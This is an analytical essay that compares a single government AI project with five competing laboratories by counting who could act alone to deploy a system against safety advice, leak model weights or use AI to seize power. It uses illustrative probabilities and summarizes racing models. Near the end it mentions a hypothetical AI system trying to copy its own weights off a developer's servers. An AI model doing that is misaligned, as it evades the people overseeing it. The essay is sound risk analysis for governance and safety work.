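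Staff at existing laboratories have already asked for more than the law gives them. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists reported it.

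In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They called for anonymous reporting to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who make risk-related information public after other routes have failed, while accepting that trade secrets deserve protection.

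A single project could adopt the same order of steps in its rules. It would have to define when the other routes had failed, perhaps by giving the panel 60 days to answer. After that, the rules would let staff tell the public that the project had ignored a danger, but would forbid them to release the weights or anything else that would help someone build the model.

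## Counting the decision points: one project against five laboratories

Whether a single project has fewer unilateral decision points than five laboratories depends on the act, so the two have to be compared one act at a time.

All the inputs below are illustrations, not estimates, but they do show which assumptions decide the comparison.

### The procedure

1. Name one act, such as publishing the model weights.
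2. List everyone who could do it in practice, whatever the rules allow.
3. Record how many of them must agree before it can happen.
4. Give each a chance of wrongly doing it, or agreeing to it, in one year.
5. Adjust for common causes, such as officials who rely on the same intelligence report.
6. Combine the chances into a yearly risk for each arrangement, and convert that into an effective count.

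The lists for the two arrangements need to be equally thorough. If the head of government counts as a danger inside a single project, the list for separate laboratories should also include the government above them, which is easy to forget.

### Deploying a system against safety advice

In five laboratories, each chief can launch a system against the safety staff's advice. If each chief has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so in a given year, and the five decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

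Suppose the director of a single project has the same 10% chance, and the head of its leading government has a 5% chance. If either can order a deployment alone, the yearly risk is 14.5%. If both must agree and they judge independently, it is 0.5%. But a director who could be dismissed for refusing might not judge independently. If the director approved half of the head of government's wrongful orders, the risk would be 2.5%, five times as high.

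This comparison favors the project because only the project requires two people to agree. Suppose a regulator had to approve every launch by the five laboratories, and approved one in ten bad launches. Each laboratory's risk would fall to 1%, and the risk for all five together to 4.9%. That is about a third of the risk in a project whose director and head of government can each act alone. For this act, requiring a second person's agreement matters more than merging the laboratories.

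A government might also press a private company to deploy a system. Adding a head of government with a 5% chance to the five chiefs raises their combined risk from 41% to 43.9%.

### Leaking the weights

Suppose each person with access to the full weights has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, ten times the rate in the earlier example. Five laboratories with 50 such people apiece have, between them, a 22% chance of at least one leak that year, and so does a single project with the same 250 people. If the project needed only 50 people, the risk would fall to 4.9%.

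If nine member states each ran a full copy with 50 people of their own, on top of a central team of 250, 700 people would have access and the chance of a leak would be 50%. Even with a central team of 50, the chance would be 39%.

A project could also grow without help from member states. Replying to readers of their note on merging, Forethought's researchers imagined the US government replacing three laboratories of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000 in order to beat China. If all the employees had access to the weights, the chance of a leak would rise from 26% to 63%.

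With a two-person rule, merging the laboratories can raise the risk of a leak even if the total number of people stays the same. An engineer who wants to leak the weights has 49 possible accomplices in a laboratory of 50 and 249 in a merged project of 250. If any two willing people in the same organization could find each other, the five laboratories would have a combined 0.6% chance of a leak and the merged project a 2.6% chance. The project would have to limit access to about 113 people to match the laboratories. Dividing its staff into compartments, so that people in one could not help people in another, would have much the same effect.

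### Seizing power

The third act is using a laboratory's or project's AI to take lasting control of a government. If each of five laboratory chiefs has an independent 1% chance of doing this in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. A single project would carry the same risk if its leader had a 4.9% chance, about five times that of each chief. This multiple shrinks as the chances grow. If each chief had a 10% chance, the risks would be equal when the project leader's chance was 41%, about four times that of each chief.

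A project's leader might well be several times as dangerous as a laboratory chief, since no rival would have AI good enough to detect hidden loyalties in the project's models. The project might also have two such leaders, the director and the head of government. If the five laboratory chiefs and the head of government each had a 1% chance of seizing power through the separate laboratories, their joint risk would be 5.9%. The project would carry about the same risk if its two leaders each had a 3% chance.

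The comparison so far treats every seizure of power as equally bad. A chief who seized power with one laboratory's AI would still face four other laboratories with comparable systems, while the leader of a single project would face none. If a seizure by the project's leader did five times as much harm, the project would be the better choice only if its leader were no more likely to attempt one than a single laboratory chief.

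A rule requiring two people to agree does little to stop someone seizing power, because that person has already decided to ignore the rules. It works only if the model cannot run without a key held by the second person. If a leader had a 5% chance of attempting a seizure and the key holder had a 10% chance of wrongly cooperating, the risk would be 0.5%. This again assumes that nobody can extract the weights from a running model.

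### The three acts side by side

The table gives each result as an effective number of laboratories. For deployment, one laboratory is a chief with a 10% chance of deploying. For leaks, it is 50 people with access, and for seizing power, it is a chief with a 1% chance of doing so.

| Act and arrangement | Yearly risk | Effective count |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploying against safety advice** | | |
| Five laboratories | 41.0% | 5 |
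| One project, either leader can act | 14.5% | 1.5 |
| One project, both must agree, independent | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| One project, both must agree, director gives in half the time | 2.5% | 0.24 |
| **Leaking the weights** | | |
| Five laboratories, 250 people in all | 22.1% | 5 |
| One project, 250 people | 22.1% | 5 |
| One project, 50 people | 4.9% | 1 |
| One project, 250 people and 50 more in each of nine states | 50.4% | 14 |
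| **Seizing power** | | |
| Five laboratories | 4.9% | 5 |
| One project, leader as likely as one chief | 1.0% | 1 |
| One project, leader about five times as likely | 4.9% | 5 |

The single project's count can range from 0.05 to 14, although it is always one organization. Counts for different acts can't be meaningfully added, because a unit stands for a different chance and a different kind of harm in each act.

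### Which inputs reverse the ranking

Halving or doubling all the chances together does not change which arrangement does better for any of the acts. This helps because nobody knows the true chances, but people may have reasonable views about their ratios, such as whether a project's director would be more or less careful than the average laboratory chief.

For deployment, the five laboratories would carry the same risk as a project in which either leader can act if each chief's chance of a wrongful launch were 3.1% instead of 10%. A regulator that stopped seven in ten wrongful launches would lower it that far. The project would also lose its advantage if its director's chance rose to about 38%, or if nine heads of government could each deploy the model on their own territory. If each head had a 5% chance, the joint risk from the nine heads and the director would be 43%.

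Shared influences on the chiefs' judgment can also reverse the ranking. If the five chiefs all relied on one shared judgment 85% of the time, and judged independently otherwise, they would be no more likely to produce a wrongful launch than the project's two leaders, because the five laboratories would amount to almost one decision point.

Whether one project or five laboratories would be more likely to leak depends on how many people have access, unless merging also changes how likely each person is to leak. A single project might vet and monitor its staff better, but Forethought's researchers expect that the US government could protect two to five projects against most state-sponsored hackers, and perhaps against the best of them. If they are right, better security is a weak argument for having only one project.

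For seizures of power, the comparison depends on how much more dangerous the project's leader would be than a laboratory chief, and how much worse a successful seizure by that leader would be. These are probably the hardest inputs to agree on, because people's views on them depend on which leader they have in mind.

### What published models compare

No published study appears to compare the number of people who could act alone inside a single project with the number in separate laboratories. Forethought's researchers considered whether the danger of misaligned AI might outweigh the danger of concentrated power, but wrote that they "haven't modeled it out". One of them later told a reader that two projects are probably better than one, and also better than six. The counts above are compatible with this. With two chiefs, the chance of a wrongful deployment would be 19%, not much above the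 single project's 14.5%, and each chief would have a rival able to resist a seizure of power.

Economists have mostly modeled how laboratories race each other. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that adding teams to a race can increase the danger of a disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes a fixed pool of industry resources and finds that dividing it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging firms can help, but only in some circumstances.

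*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. In its model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. Each laboratory therefore keeps the full benefit of its own speed while bearing only part of the danger. With three laboratories, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as would justify it under a rule binding all three.

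The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three laboratories racing through it have a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and calculates the rest:

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
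|---|---|---|---|
| One rule on pace for all laboratories | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

By Gan's formula, a single developer would choose the same pace as the common rule, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all the danger its speed added. If five laboratories each independently carried that developer's risk of about 6%, the chance of catastrophe would be 26%. Gan's figure is 81%, equivalent to about 28 independent laboratories at that risk. The procedure above may therefore understate the risk from five laboratories, since it gives each chief the same chance however many rivals there are.

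The figures depend heavily on the assumed danger. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe for three racing laboratories, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and the model cannot reproduce the assumed race if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed.

Even if the model is right, it gives no reason to prefer a merger to regulation. Separate laboratories also reach the 6% figure if a common rule binds all of them. If one of the three slowed to the coordinated pace alone, the other two would slow only partly and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. The model assumes that a developer sticks to the pace it has chosen, with no director overriding the safety authority and nobody leaking the weights. It therefore leaves out the dangers that might make a single project as risky as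 five laboratories.

In the simple count, chiefs who judge alike are less likely to include one reckless person. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a race to deploy too early becomes more likely when firms' technologies are more alike. Laboratories that share methods might therefore each be more likely to launch too soon, which could cancel the benefit of having fewer independent judgments. The paper also finds that firms sometimes wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments.

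### Counting by year or by level of capability

Comparing yearly risk is fair only if both arrangements take the same number of years. One reader of Forethought's note suggested comparing them at the same level of capability instead, because the dangers depend on how capable the AI is, not on the date.

Suppose five laboratories took 18 months to get through Gan's dangerous period and a single project took 69 months. With a 41% annual chance of a wrongful deployment, the laboratories would have a 55% chance of at least one over the whole period. The project's annual chance would be only 14.5%, but its total chance would be 59% because it would be exposed for almost four times as long. The project would look worse on this measure, even though going slowly makes AI safer in Gan's model.

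A yearly chance is a poor measure for a project that moves slowly, because it would finish fewer new systems each year and its leaders would have fewer occasions to override the safety authority. Counting by decision might be better than counting by year, if the number of decisions could be estimated. The longer period would also matter much less if both leaders had to agree. At 2.5% a year, the risk over 69 months would be 13.5%.

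### Severity

The procedure gives the chance that something goes wrong but doesn't measure how bad it would be, so reaching a single verdict requires weighing the acts against each other. If a wrongful deployment counts as 1 unit of harm, a leak as 5 and a seizure of power as 50, then at the risks in the table the five laboratories would cause an average of 4.0 units a year. A project in which 50 people had access and either leader could deploy would cause 0.4 units a year from deployment and leaks. It would do less total harm than the laboratories as long as its leader's annual chance of seizing power was below 7.2%, about seven times that of a laboratory chief.

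If a seizure of power through a single project were five times as harmful as one by a laboratory's chief, the limit would fall from 7.2% to 1.4%. As the harm from every seizure of power rises, the other two acts matter less, until the comparison depends entirely on the leader. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about merging, because one worries most about accidents and the other about dictatorship.

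### Whether anyone can undo the act

The project could withdraw a deployed system, at least at first, but it could not recall leaked weights. A simple way to account for this is to count only the cases that others fail to reverse. If others could stop nine in ten wrongful deployments before serious harm, the five laboratories' yearly risk would fall from 41% to 4.9%, while the risk of a leak would stay at 22%. Reducing access to the weights would then be far more useful than restraining the chiefs.

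Even reversible mistakes cause problems. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people use up resources undoing them, that the harm may come before anyone notices, and that opponents may get into a wasteful tug-of-war. A single project would avoid a tug-of-war between laboratories, but a head of government and a safety authority could still keep restarting and halting the same system.

### Repeated decisions

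Because small yearly risks add up, at least one wrongful deployment over ten years would be almost certain with the five laboratories and 79% likely in the project where either leader could act alone. Requiring both leaders to agree would still leave a 22% chance if the director gave in half of the time.

This assumes an independent chance every year, but some of the risk may depend on who holds office. If 5% of heads of government would override a safety authority and the rest never would, one leader serving for ten years would carry a total risk of 5%, and three successive leaders would carry 14.3%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related point that people might prevent catastrophic misuse for some time, only for it to happen later, when the AI systems, the institutions or the people in charge have changed. A count made when the project is founded would need revising after each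 election and each change of director, and whenever a new model gave the same people more power.

### Who could respond afterwards

The count also assumes that nobody learns from a failed attempt. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify that their AI systems are safe, calls the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n naive for AI systems that might each cause a catastrophe alone. If developers saw one system competently trying to copy its own weights off their servers, they would probably watch all similar systems more closely or shut them down, which would lower the chance of a later success.

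The same applies to people. Suppose each person with access has a 0.2% chance of trying to leak the weights in a given year, and half of all attempts succeed. Suppose also that a failed attempt alerts the project, which then prevents any more that year. The alert lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 50% to 38% for the project with 700 people, but only from 22.1% to 19.7% for a project with 250. Five laboratories of 50 that learned only from their own failures would have a 21.7% chance of at least one leak between them, so sharing one warning across all 250 people lowers the risk by only two percentage points.

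The number of decision points does not capture how well others could respond after a unilateral deployment. If one of five laboratories deployed a system, the other four could still help contain it. In a single project, the people best equipped to respond would be working for the director who had ordered the deployment.
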